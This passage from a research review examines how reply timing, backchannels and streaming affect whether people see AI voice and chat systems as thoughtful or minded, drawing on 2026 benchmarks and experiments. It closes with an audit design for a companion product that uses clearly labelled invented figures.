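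Attuned replies reliably made the counsellor seem more empathic, raising its average score from about 44 to 51 on a scale that adds up twelve ratings. Copying the person's movements did not reliably make it seem more empathic. The copying may have made the counsellor seem slightly more human, but that result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The attuned replies both used more of the person's own words and expressed more warmth, so the empathy result could support either the view that responsiveness matters most or the view that words do.

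Participants' written comments suggest that bad timing could spoil the effect. Several said that the counsellor had cut them off. One who had paused to think in the middle of an answer wrote that "it didn't seem responsive", although the counsellor had responded too soon. Its replies were also not especially quick, beginning an average of 1.54 seconds after the system received the final transcript, not counting the time it took to detect the end of the turn. A system can be slow to answer and still interrupt, and users may experience both as a failure to listen.

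This evidence is only suggestive because the researchers did not vary how often the counsellor interrupted, and people who were cut off may simply have had a worse conversation. An experiment would need to have the same system interrupt some people and not others, then ask both groups the same questions.

### Listening signals

Backchannels such as "mm-hm" depend on timing even more than replies do, because they have hardly any content. They have to come when the speaker would welcome a sign of attention, and not so late that they sound like an attempt to take over. Züfle and colleagues added a small network that uses the internal activity of a full-duplex model to estimate, moment by moment, the probability that a person would give a backchannel next. When the probability passes a set threshold, the model has to produce a backchannel and chooses the words, such as "yeah" or "right".

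The timing test used 35 short clips of people talking, each with one backchannel, in three versions. One version kept the real backchannel, one had a backchannel placed by the model, and one had the real backchannel moved to a random point. Twelve people took part, with four rating each version from 1 to 5 for how appropriate the backchannel was. The average ratings were 4.34 for the human timing, 4.37 for the model's and 3.77 for random placement. The human and model ratings did not differ reliably, but both were reliably higher than the ratings for random placement.

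Listeners could evidently hear whether a backchannel came at a sensible moment. Yet a randomly placed "uh-huh" still scored well above the middle of the scale, so they did not mind it much. They were listening to a recording of somebody else's conversation, though, and a person in the middle of a sentence may be more sensitive to a misplaced "uh-huh". In the yoked experiment by Gratch and colleagues, an animated listener's badly timed nods seemed to make speakers less fluent.

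There is little evidence from people talking to voice assistants that give backchannels. *TurnNat* (Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) cites research, including work on voice agents for older adults, as evidence that how a system handles interruptions and backchannels can influence whether people trust and rely on it. However, people can trust a system without perceiving a mind in it, as they do with a calculator.

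Adding listening signals such as "mm-hm" to make an assistant seem attentive can also make it interrupt more often. When Züfle and colleagues set PersonaPlex to give backchannels at about the human rate, it started to reply during 63 per cent of the pauses in one set of real recordings, compared with 44 per cent without the added network. At the setting that produced the most backchannels, the figure was 77 per cent. A smaller model showed no such increase at the human rate, so the problem may be avoidable.

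### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

Engineers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test conversations with scoring rules, to compare full-duplex models. The broadest is probably the one in *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026). It contains 4,691 test cases from casual conversations, meetings, customer service calls and interviews, a little over half from real recordings. Each case calls for one of eight actions. The researchers tested 14 models, but only ten, including all four commercial ones, could take the tests that required a live exchange.

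| Action | What the model should do | Success of four commercial models (%) | Success of open models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Fall silent when the user interrupts | 100 | 95–99 |
| Wait | Stay silent while the user pauses | 89–100 | 9–98 |
| Ignore | Stay silent when speech is not meant for it | 69–99 | 12–99 |
| Recover | Resume after an interruption | 78–97 | 4–61 |
| Hold the floor | Keep talking when the user only gives a backchannel or similar signal | 57–73 | 47–92 |
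| Take the turn | Start a reply within the right interval | 28–41 | 8–65 |
| Interrupt | Cut in when there is good reason | 0–9 | 3–68 |
| Backchannel | Give a short signal while the user keeps talking | 0–4 | 0–31 |

The commercial models always stopped when interrupted, but they took 1.6 to 2.4 seconds on average, long enough to talk over most of a sentence. They hardly ever gave backchannels. All 14 models also had trouble starting replies at the right moment, especially the quick replies that people manage by prediction. On average, they succeeded in 61 per cent of cases that called for a delayed reply, 21 per cent of those that called for a slight overlap and 8 per cent of those that called for an immediate reply.

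Dong and colleagues also used another AI model to judge whether the model's later behaviour made sense. For example, a model can be right to keep talking when a listener signals that it should be briefer, but it should then be briefer. Models kept talking in 85 per cent of such cases and shortened what they were saying in about 5 per cent of those. They usually got the timing right but rarely acted on the content of the signal. A user who noticed only the timing in a brief test would miss this.

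TurnNat judges a whole conversation by how typical its timing is. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 250 hours of natural conversation to predict who will be speaking over the next two seconds. They divide those two seconds into four slices, and in each slice each of the two speakers is either talking or not. That gives eight yes-or-no answers and so 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. The model assigns a probability *p* to each pattern, and the score depends on the surprise of the pattern that actually follows:

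surprise = −log *p*

With natural logarithms, a pattern with a probability of 0.2 has a surprise of 1.6, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. The program averages the surprise over the moments just before somebody starts or stops speaking. It then combines this average equally with the average for the most surprising quarter of those starts and stops, so that one bad interruption still counts in a long, otherwise smooth conversation.

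The researchers tested the score on 1,000 pairs of clips, each pairing a real conversation with a copy whose timing had been altered, for instance by delaying a reply by more than a second or adding extra backchannels. TurnNat gave the real clip the better score in 88 per cent of pairs. Individual listeners were less consistent, preferring the real timing in 70 per cent of their judgements on a sample of 150 pairs. Even when the change was a late reply, about a quarter of judgements favoured the altered clip. TurnNat therefore measures how far timing departs from the norm, which is not the same as how much listeners mind.

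Soltani and Boulianne's benchmark for French scores people as well as machines, and shows a similar difference. It uses phone calls between friends and relatives in Canada, and hotel bookings in which a hidden human operator played the part of an automated system. The benchmark's rules say a listener should never take over during a pause, but people on the Canadian calls did so in 19 per cent of cases. After an interruption, people took 1.6 seconds to respond in the phone calls and 2.2 seconds in the bookings. PersonaPlex took 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, which the benchmark counts as better. An AI judge also gave a cascaded French system's answers to interruptions in the bookings 3.47 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the human operator's. A model that improves on these scores may therefore be talking less like a person.

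### From natural timing to perceived mind

None of these experiments asked people whether a voice system that timed its replies well seemed more able to think, plan or feel. Templeton and colleagues asked about the connection between two people. Züfle and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had listeners judge whether the timing in recordings of human conversations was appropriate or natural. The benchmarks score behaviour and use human listeners, if at all, only to check the scoring.

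The two virtual reality experiments came closer to measuring perceived mind. Maslych and colleagues asked whether each character was "reliable, competent, and interactive". These qualities overlap a little with agency, but people could also attribute them to a good satellite navigation system. Gomez and colleagues asked whether the counsellor was warm, sympathetic and caring, which sounds more like experience, though the ratings may reflect only the counsellor's kind wording. Their questions about humanness were about how synthetic the counsellor looked and how mechanically it moved.

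There is some reason to expect timing to affect perceived mind. People take short gaps between turns as a sign that two speakers are connecting, and they may do the same when one speaker is a machine. Infants treated a faceless robot as a social partner when it reacted to them. But an adult who knows that a program is answering can also explain a quick reply by the program's speed. Nearly half of Maslych's participants gave speed as the main reason for choosing their favourite character. People also praise websites for being fast, so this preference may not mean that participants perceived more mind in the character.

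One result suggests that people can feel understood by AI characters despite long delays. At the end of Maslych's experiment, 49 of the 54 participants agreed that the characters had understood them, although a third of their conversations had involved delays of 6.5 seconds. Perhaps the replies made enough sense that the wait did not matter. But the researchers asked about all nine characters together, so participants may have felt less understood by the slow characters than by the quick ones without giving a lower overall answer.

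The same set-up could fill much of this gap in the research, because it already varies the delay while keeping the model that writes the replies constant. Researchers would need to ask participants about each character's capacity to plan, remember and feel, and to use a system fast enough to answer within a fifth of a second. They would also have to remove the button, so that the characters could misjudge pauses, and vary how often this happened separately from the delay.

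## Does a delay make a written answer seem more thoughtful?

In spoken conversation, people answer within a fraction of a second, so a slow voice system can seem inattentive. But in typed chat, a person needs time to read, think and type, so a full paragraph that arrives in under a second almost certainly came from a machine. Users might take that speed as a sign that the program was attending to them or that it had not thought about the question.

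### Waiting for the first word

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 US adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each did three tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend, with help from a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The first word of every answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group. The rest then appeared piece by piece, at the same speed for everyone. During the wait, people saw only a pulsing cursor.

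Participants then rated the answers on seven scales from 1 to 7. The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The gap between 2 and 9 seconds is about a third of a standard deviation, and waiting 20 seconds instead of 9 made almost no difference. People also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19), but with seven ratings tested, that difference (p = 0.028) could easily be chance. The result for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) is stronger. Delay made no reliable difference to the other five ratings, which included trust and how well the chatbot had understood the task.

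People also sent about as many prompts, and copied and pasted about as often, when they waited 20 seconds for each answer as when they waited 2. The kind of task mattered more. They sent an average of 6.2 prompts for tasks that involved producing something new and 5.1 for those that involved giving advice.

In the 2-second group, 27 per cent said they noticed a delay, compared with 66 per cent of the 9-second group and 82 per cent of the 20-second group. Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who noticed a delay how it affected them. Nearly half said it mattered little or not at all. Forty-three took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others suspected a technical fault, including one who wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

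Those 43 people were only 18 per cent of the participants, so conscious reasoning about the delay may explain only part of the difference in ratings. Each person experienced one delay, so nobody could compare a quick answer with a slow one from the same chatbot, though people may have compared this chatbot with the ones they normally used.

### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found a much larger effect outside the laboratory, but it came from how an answer appeared on the screen. They studied records from compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture website where visitors type a prompt and two unnamed AI models answer it side by side. Visitors can give either answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, ask a follow-up question, and vote for the better model or call a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after this feedback.

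In March 2026, the site began to store answers to save money. When somebody entered a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the software chose at random between requesting a fresh answer, which streamed as the model wrote it, and replaying a stored one. The programmers meant replays to look like streaming, with a short pause after each piece of text. But a bug cut the pauses short, so a typical replay filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a typical fresh answer to the same set of prompts.

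The random draw matters because speed and content are usually related. Hard questions tend to get long answers, which take longer to write, and some of the best models are slow because they reason at length before they reply. A simple comparison of fast and slow answers would mix the effects of speed and quality. On compar:IA, a random draw determined which visitors saw a replay. Chen and colleagues checked that, for the same model and prompt, replays and fresh answers went to similar visitors at similar times and were almost equally long.

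Replays won 22 per cent of the 474 votes between a replay and a fresh answer. The cleanest comparison comes from conversations in which the software could have replayed either answer. In those, the answer on the left won half the votes when both answers were fresh and 49 per cent when both were replays. When only one was a replay, the replay won 26 per cent. The study's main estimate, which compares answers to the same prompt, is that a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4.

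Every stored text had once been a fresh answer for somebody else, so Chen and colleagues could also compare each text with itself. The 265 texts that had taken part in decisive votes in both forms won, on average, 57 per cent of those votes when they streamed and 29 per cent when they appeared at once. Chance did not decide which visitors saw these texts in which form, so on its own this comparison is weaker evidence than the lottery. But it shows that lower quality was not why the stored texts lost.

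Visitors could also label the content when they voted. When the same text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. They may not have doubted any particular statement in it, and perhaps chose the labels to justify a preference they already had.

Thumbs reactions suggest that replays were penalised partly because the answer beside them was still appearing. Fresh answers shown beside other fresh answers got a thumbs-up 5.6 per cent of the time. The rate for replays was 3.0 percentage points lower when the other answer was fresh, but only 1.4 points lower when both were replays.

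The prompts were not typical of what people ask chatbots, because the software could replay an answer only if somebody had recently entered the same prompt. Many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, or exercises that visitors repeated word for word. The ten most common prompts account for 62 per cent of the answers in the comparison. The estimated penalty was 48 points for answers above 1,500 characters and 19 points for those below 300, but a formal test did not confirm that it increased with length.

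### Waiting for a streamed answer to finish

To find out whether people give credit for a longer wait when they can watch the answer unfold, Chen and colleagues needed streamed answers that differed only in speed. They first worked out how slow each answer was for its kind:

slowness = log(time taken) − log(time expected)

The expected time is how long the same model typically took that month to produce the same amount of text and visible reasoning. With natural logarithms, a slowness of 0.7 means the answer took about twice as long as expected.

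Some questions may still take longer for reasons this calculation misses, so Chen and colleagues also used congestion. When many people use a model at once, everyone's answers slow down. On compar:IA, a fault in the site's own server also let one slow model hold up other visitors' requests. For each visitor, the researchers measured how slow the same model had been for everybody else that day, and used only the part of the visitor's wait that this predicted. Economists call such a measure an instrumental variable. A single visitor hardly affects congestion, and congestion should have little to do with what that visitor asks, so congestion lengthens the wait almost as an experimenter would.

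The method works only if congestion affects visitors solely through the wait. That isn't quite true here, because models wrote somewhat less reasoning on congested days and a blocked server may have slowed the whole site.

In 324,029 conversations, where answers typically took 20 seconds, answers that took longer than usual did not win more votes. The congestion estimate for doubling the time ranges from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, so longer waits are unlikely to win many more votes. By comparison, answers with about 2.7 times as much text won 13.9 points more often.

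Slow answers did make visitors less likely to continue. About 23 per cent of visitors asked a second question, and each doubling of the response time in the first exchange lowered that share by about 1.3 points (1.8 points per natural-log unit). Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were about one to two minutes. Votes don't measure this effect, because a delay that slows both answers doesn't change which one wins.

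Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free website offering access to ChatGPT between 2023 and 2025. They analysed 4.4 million replies and compared models in use during the same hour. Users sent another message after 39 per cent of replies, and a unit of slowness lowered that share by 1.3 percentage points, or by 1.8 on the congestion estimate. Here most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. The congestion estimate showed a clear effect for the older GPT-3.5 models but no reliable one for GPT-4 and its successors.

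Tan's participants kept prompting even when they had to wait 20 seconds, but they were being paid to finish their tasks. Visitors to a website can leave if they don't want to wait, and they may also leave because the answer satisfied them. The number of follow-up questions is therefore a better measure of patience than of what people think of the AI.

### Four explanations

One explanation of these results is that people treat time as a sign of deliberation. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people rated a poem or painting more highly if they believed it had taken longer to make. Tan and colleagues describe a study of image generators in which users often took a longer wait to mean that the AI was "thinking harder", and sometimes rated the result more highly even though it was identical.

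A second explanation is that people value work they can see. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, had 266 people search for the same trip on a simulated travel website. Most waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Some saw a changing list of the sites the service was supposedly searching and the fares it had found, while others saw only a progress bar. Everyone got the same flights. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw the list rated the value of the service at 5.36 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Longer waits tended to lower the rating in both groups.

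In a second experiment, 118 people used two rival sites, one of which gave results instantly while the other took 30 or 60 seconds. When the slow site showed its search, 62 per cent preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63 per cent after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42 and 23 per cent. Streaming an answer may also make people more willing to wait, since they can watch the program write it.

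Streamed text may also be easier to read than a full block of text, which people tend to skim. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated text highest in quality when it appeared slightly faster than they could read, which was also the pace they found most comfortable. In another study they cite, people accepted AI answers more readily when the text appeared word by word instead of line by line, because they felt more absorbed in it.

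The designers of compar:IA instead expected a faster response to seem more fluent or reliable. On this fourth explanation, people take speed as a sign of competence.

| Explanation | First word comes later (Tan and colleagues) | Same text appears at once (Chen and colleagues) | Streamed answer takes longer (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time as deliberation | Fits, up to 9 seconds | Fits if people count writing time as thinking time | Poor fit, since longer answer times won no more votes |
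| Visible work | No clear prediction, since a cursor shows little work | Fits | Fits, since extra time adds no extra work to see |
| Ease of reading | No clear prediction, since the text streamed at one speed | Fits | Fits, since a slower pace does not make text easier to read |
| Speed as competence | Does not fit | Does not fit | Poor fit, since longer answer times lost no votes |

The deliberation explanation is hard to reconcile with the replays because compar:IA shows the two answers together once both models have begun, so visitors waited equally long for the first text of the replay and the fresh answer. The explanation could still hold if a few seconds of writing make an answer look considered and further seconds add nothing. That would match Tan's finding that 20 seconds did no better than 9, and a typical streamed answer on compar:IA lasted long enough to pass that point. However,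 Chen and colleagues warn against combining the two results into one curve, because Tan delayed the first word while congestion lengthened the whole answer.

People may favor streamed answers because they see the model working or because the text is easier to read, and the records from compar:IA fit both explanations equally well. To test which is right, Chen and colleagues propose showing people the same streamed answer and telling half of them that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model does. If streaming loses its advantage among those people, they were crediting effort, but if it keeps the advantage, the text was probably just easier to follow.

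### When slowness counts against a machine

People sometimes prefer machines that answer quickly. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) asked 486 people to rate, from 1 to 7, the accuracy of sales forecasts that supposedly came from either a colleague or a statistical program called StatCast. Some forecasts were described as coming "immediately" and others "after a long pause", or in similar words.

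| Source of the forecast | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Program | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Taking longer made the colleague seem much more accurate and the program slightly less so. Participants thought a slow forecast had taken more effort in both cases, but the effort raised their opinion only of the colleague. About four in five people thought forecasting sales was hard for a human, and about the same share thought it was easy for an algorithm, so the program's extra effort did not make it seem careful.

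If this is right, how people interpret a delay depends on how hard the task seems. In two further experiments with 100 people each, Efendić and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing how much information was available for each prediction. People rated slow predictions as more accurate when there was little information, but when there was plenty, they rated them as less accurate in one experiment and no different in the other. Across both levels of difficulty, slowness still reliably improved ratings for the human colleague but not for the program.

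People may think it is harder for a program to write advice for a friend than to forecast sales, which could explain why Tan's participants gave credit for a delay and StatCast's judges did not. The two groups also answered different questions. An answer can seem more thoughtful without seeming more accurate, and Tan's participants did not trust slow answers more. StatCast's judges also read about a delay instead of experiencing one.

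In another experiment, repeated delays lowered people's ratings. The 236 participants each saw twelve football predictions from StatCast, either all fast or all slow. The slow group's average rating of the predictions' quality fell from 4.33 for the first to 3.96 for the last, while the fast group's stayed at about 4.75.

In a master's thesis, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) tested the same idea on answers in words. Participants received answers to simple and complex questions after 0.4 or 6 seconds and said whether they believed them. In the typed version, 36 people tended to believe quick answers to simple questions and slow answers to complex ones, consistent with Efendić's account, but the pattern was not statistically reliable. In a spoken version, 34 people tended to believe quick answers more in general.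 Six seconds is an extremely long silence in speech, so people may interpret the same delay differently in speech and text. Both samples were too small to detect a modest effect.

### Quick replies and the feeling of company

In *Faster is Not Always Better* (2018), Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues gave a chatbot delays that grew with the complexity of the user's message and its own reply. The delays made the chatbot seem more human, increased social presence and left users more satisfied. Social presence is closer to perceived mind than ratings of answer quality are. *Beyond Words* (2025) points out that participants in such studies knew they were talking to a program, and treats this as a gap in the evidence. This knowledge is an advantage for studying perceived mind, because people who know there is no human operator cannot be attributing the pauses to one.

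A later laboratory experiment by the same team, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that a delay had opposite effects on new and experienced chatbot users. The 202 participants used a chatbot to choose a mobile phone plan, and it replied either almost instantly or after an average of 2.3 seconds. On a seven-point scale, the delay raised social presence, the sense of human contact, by 0.69 points among people who had never used a chatbot and lowered it by 0.51 among those who had. The two groups rated the delayed chatbot similarly, but newcomers felt less social presence than experienced users when replies were instant.

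The team's explanation is that newcomers judge a chatbot by their experience of chatting with people, who can't answer instantly, while experienced users expect software to be quick and find a pause odd. All of Tan's participants were experienced users, so by this reasoning delays should have put them off. Perhaps a pause can make an answer seem more considered without making the chatbot feel more like company. Expectations may also have changed now that many chatbots offer a "thinking" mode that takes longer in order to give a better answer. The phone-plan chatbot followed prepared dialogues, so its pause served no obvious purpose.

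Very quick replies can make a person seem like a machine. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, with 138 human customer service agents and more than 250,000 chats. When an AI tool suggested replies, the agents responded 22 per cent faster and their messages scored higher for empathy. But some customers reached an agent only after a chatbot had failed to help them. If the agent replied too quickly, these customers suspected that they were still talking to a chatbot and their mood worsened, while slower replies improved it.

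The evidence about speed is indirect because the experiment did not vary speed directly. According to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the company gave agents the tool on different dates, so replies became faster at the same time as their wording changed. Still, the new wording was more empathetic on average, so it is unlikely to have made customers suspect a chatbot.

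The calculation about prompt replies and the odds of a human partner helps to explain the customers' suspicion. In typed chat, machines reply promptly more often than people do, the reverse of what the calculation assumed, because almost any program can produce three sentences in a second, which almost no person can do. Customers who have just dealt with a chatbot also start with higher odds that the next message comes from one.

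### From thoughtful answers to perceived mind

Most of these experiments asked people to rate an answer or a service, which people can do without thinking about a mind. Tan's questionnaire defined thoughtful answers partly as ones that considered the nuances of the task. Buell and Norton's participants valued a travel website more when they saw it working, but probably few of them thought it could plan or feel. In Tan's study, ratings of how well the chatbot had grasped the task, the measure closest to a mental capacity, did not change with the delay. Her data therefore support a narrower claim than her conclusion, in NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, that timing shapes how people perceive intelligence.

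Users' comments bear more directly on perceived mind. In *Watching AI Think*, users of an emotionally supportive chatbot described it as pausing to think about them and understand what they needed. Users of a chatbot that offered expertise described a more mechanical effort to produce a good suggestion. The way a chatbot talked seems to have affected whether users interpreted its pause as attention or computation. But they also saw the chatbot's reasoning on the screen, so their comments do not show how they would have interpreted a pause without that reasoning.

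A delay can therefore contribute to an impression of mind, but it works differently from the responsiveness that made infants follow a faceless robot's turns. Tan's 9-second wait was the same whatever the person had typed, so its length gave no information about how the program had handled the message, and people had to connect waiting with thinking themselves. This fits the view that prior beliefs matter most, as do the opposite reactions of new and experienced users. A delay that grows with the difficulty of the message does depend on what the person typed, but in the phone-plan experiment, the impressions of people who got such delays did not differ from those of people who got fixed ones.

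Chen's result is more directly useful to research on perceived mind as a warning about method. Visitors called the same words superficial or incorrect when a replay showed them all at once. A researcher comparing how conscious two chatbots seem, or how well they understand, could make the same mistake if only one streams its answers. Both chatbots need the same delay before the first word and the same streaming speed, even when the comparison is only about what they say.

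## Designing and auditing AI interfaces for the impression of mind

Suppose many users of a voice companion with an animated face come to think it has feelings, and the company that sells it, or a regulator, wants to know why. The companion has a near-human voice, answers quickly, says "mm-hm" while people talk and mentions its own moods. Any of these could be responsible. Experiments on other machines are only a rough guide, because the effect of a cue depends on what else a machine does.

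Asking users helps to identify possible causes of perceived mind. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes and then describe what had made it seem human or not. About 32 per cent mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24 per cent whether it understood their point of view and 23 per cent how fast it replied. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, although 75 per cent rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely conscious when asked in a questionnaire.

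People often don't know what influenced them. Participants who detected human timing in a robot could not say which cues they had used. To find the cause, an auditor has to give separate groups versions of the product that differ in only one cue.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second experiment shows why an audit must vary one cue at a time. They gave 2,400 people in six countries chatbots that differed in two bundles of features. One bundle combined varied reply speed with informal language, uneven message length, a human emoji and a name such as Alex. The other combined warmth, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. On a five-point scale, the bundles raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 and 0.18 points, and by 0.39 together. Neither reliably changed ratings of consciousness. Because reply speed was bundled with emoji and informal language, the experiment can't show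 whether speed had any effect.

### Changing one cue at a time

For the voice companion, an auditor could compare the full product with seven altered versions.

| Cue | Altered version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Face | A still icon replaces the avatar | Words, voice, timing |
| Voice | Software flattens the pitch and rhythm | Words, start of each reply |
| Reply speed | Every reply starts two seconds later | Words, voice, face |
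| Link between delay and message | The product uses its normal delays in shuffled order | Words, average delay, spread of delays |
| Backchannels | The same "mm-hm"s play at random moments | Their number and sound |
| Responsiveness as a whole | The person watches a recording of another user's session | Everything the companion says and does |
| Talk about itself | The companion never mentions feelings of its own | Face, voice, timing |

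Shuffling the original delays among replies breaks the link between delay and message while keeping the delays as irregular as before. Adding random jitter also breaks that link, but it makes the delays more irregular, which can itself make a machine seem human-operated. Each reply has to be ready before its assigned delay runs out, so engineers have to add the same minimum wait to every version of the system, including the full product.

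The recording is a yoked control for the whole conversation, so it has to include both sides and cover a topic the viewer chose.

It is hard to keep the wording the same across versions of an interface, even if they all use the same language model and instructions, because people may talk differently to each version and the model's replies depend on what they say. People said almost twice as much to an animated listener that nodded. An auditor can start with a scripted exchange, in which everyone hears the same words, and follow it with a free conversation. The auditor can then check the logs of the free conversations to see whether one version talked more, agreed more or mentioned itself more often.

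The auditor also has to check that people got the intended timing. Tan and colleagues recorded the delay before every answer and excluded the 63 of 309 participants whose typical wait was more than 20 per cent longer than planned. That limit allows an extra four seconds on a 20-second wait and 0.4 seconds on a two-second one. Spoken conversation would need a much tighter limit, because a fifth of a second matters there.

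Each version then needs separate scores for the four judgements that people group together as "understanding". Questionnaires can measure the companion's perceived agency and experience, and separate items can measure how thoughtful its answers seemed. Logs can record how people treated it, for instance whether they said goodbye before leaving. Testing whether it seems human requires a different group of participants, because the others know they are talking to software.

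Testing seven altered versions on four outcomes requires 28 comparisons. If no cue had any effect, the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce one or two apparent effects on average (28 × 0.05 = 1.4). The auditor should therefore name the main outcome in advance and use a stricter threshold.

### A worked audit

All the results in this example are invented. The auditor chooses perceived experience, rated from 1 to 7, as the main outcome. Ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the smallest difference the company cares about is 0.3 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation. The number of people needed for each version is

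n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

The difference measured in standard deviations is d, while z₁ depends on the threshold for a reliable result and z₂ on the chance of detecting a real effect. Dividing the 5 per cent threshold among seven comparisons gives z₁ = 2.69, and an 80 per cent chance of detection gives z₂ = 0.84. The formula then gives 2 × 3.53² / 0.25², or about 400 people per version, so an audit of eight versions needs 3,200.

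| Version | Experience (1–7) | Agency (1–7) | Thoughtful answers (1–7) | Said goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full product | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 60% |
| Still icon | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 55% |
| Flat voice | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Replies two seconds later | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 46% |
| Shuffled delays | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 57% |
| Backchannels at random | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 52% |
| Another user's session | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Not applicable |
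| No talk of its own feelings | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 56% |

With 400 people per version, a difference of about 0.23 points on a scale, or about ten percentage points in the share of people who say goodbye, is reliable. What the companion says about its feelings has the largest effect on how much feeling people attribute to it, followed by its voice and then by whether it responds to them at all. Slower replies make its answers seem less thoughtful and make people less likely to say goodbye, but they hardly affect how much feeling people attribute to it. A company worried that users think the companion suffers should therefore rewrite its lines before changing the avatar or the delays. An auditor who had asked only how thoughtful the answers seemed would have wrongly attributed the problem to the delays.

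An audit that removes one cue at a time can miss cues that make up for each other. The infants studied by Johnson and colleagues followed a furry object's turns when it had both a face and responses, and almost as much when it had only one of these, but not when it had neither. Removing only the face or only the responses would have made it seem that neither mattered much.

To detect this, the auditor can add a bare version with all the alterations except the recording. In the example, those six alterations lower perceived experience by 1.5 points in total, so the bare version should score about 1.9 if the cues' effects add up. A much lower score would mean that when one cue was removed, the remaining cues had kept the score up.

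Real effects may also be smaller than those in the example. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study found an effect of 0.20 points on ratings with a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is about 0.17 standard deviations. An audit with 400 people per version would have about a 40 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. It would need roughly 860 people per version for an 80 per cent chance.

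Combining both bundles reliably made the chatbot seem more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. A product that passes an audit in one country could still give a strong impression of mind in another.

Testing every version for weeks would be expensive, so the auditor might run a month-long test of only the full product, the flat voice, the version that doesn't mention feelings and the shuffled delays. The shuffled delays made no difference at first, but a cue can take time to work, as a chatbot's manner seemed to in the trials by Kirk and colleagues. With three comparisons, each version needs about 335 people at the end of the month. If 30 per cent drop out, the auditor has to start with about 480 per version, or 1,900 in all. People who find a version cold may be the most likely to leave, so the auditor should ask dropouts for their ratings too.

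### The reverse mirror test

In the classic mirror test, researchers check whether an animal can use its reflection to examine its own body. In September 2026, the philosophical paper *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) proposed reversing this to test whether people looking at a machine see too much of themselves in it.

The reasoning behind the test resembles the calculation about prompt replies and the odds that a partner is human. Training on vast amounts of human writing makes a sentence such as "I am afraid of being erased" likely even from a system that isn't conscious, so the sentence is weak evidence of consciousness. Khadangi's argument doesn't need exact probabilities. Signs of a mind become weaker evidence as developers imitate them more skilfully.

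The test varies two things independently, one of which is the interface. People would talk to the same model through four interfaces: one that avoids the word "I", one that allows it, one that adds a continuing life story, and one that encourages talk of fear and self-reflection. Since the underlying system stays the same, any difference in ratings of consciousness would come from the observers.

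The other factor is a hidden property that Khadangi calls causal liability. Roughly, a process has it if its decisions change the conditions under which that same process makes later decisions, and no copy can take over its history. To vary this property, engineers would build two systems that talk in the same way. One would run as a series of replaceable processes with an external memory. The other would learn continuously and irreversibly from its own decisions. Khadangi predicts that people will respond to the surface and miss the hidden difference, and accepts that the diagnosis would be substantially weakened if people instead ignored the surface and reliably tracked the hidden property.

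That second outcome is hardly possible, because if the two systems really behave identically, people have no information about which is which. If people did tell them apart, the engineers had probably failed to match the behaviour. We therefore can't learn much about observers from this half of the test. The other half would largely repeat what Kang and Kirk and their colleagues found about emotional language, though it would vary the wording for a single model more systematically than Kang did.

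The choice of hidden property is also open to dispute. Causal liability comes from Khadangi's own theory of what makes a subject of experience, and people who reject that theory have no reason to care whether observers track this property. Khadangi's experiments intervene on language models to test how one choice of word affects their later internal states, and don't measure anyone's impression of a machine. The proposed surface changes cover wording, names and avatars, but not timing.

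Responsiveness would be a better hidden property for studying timing, because researchers can measure it without settling what consciousness is. They can make two partners behave alike while only one reacts to the person. The replays in perceptual crossing experiments did this, and students who could only hear their partner did no better than chance at telling which one was live. The students could in principle have found the difference by probing, so the experiment could have come out either way.

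Khadangi's first interface avoids "I". Comșa recommends a similar design, but only for when an AI is asked whether it is conscious. The AI could describe the scientific uncertainty without using the first person, since "I have no self" is a confusing thing for a machine to say. Khadangi suggests that suppressing all such language could hide evidence that mattered for a future system's welfare, if that system did have experiences.

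### Slowing a chatbot down to make it seem less human

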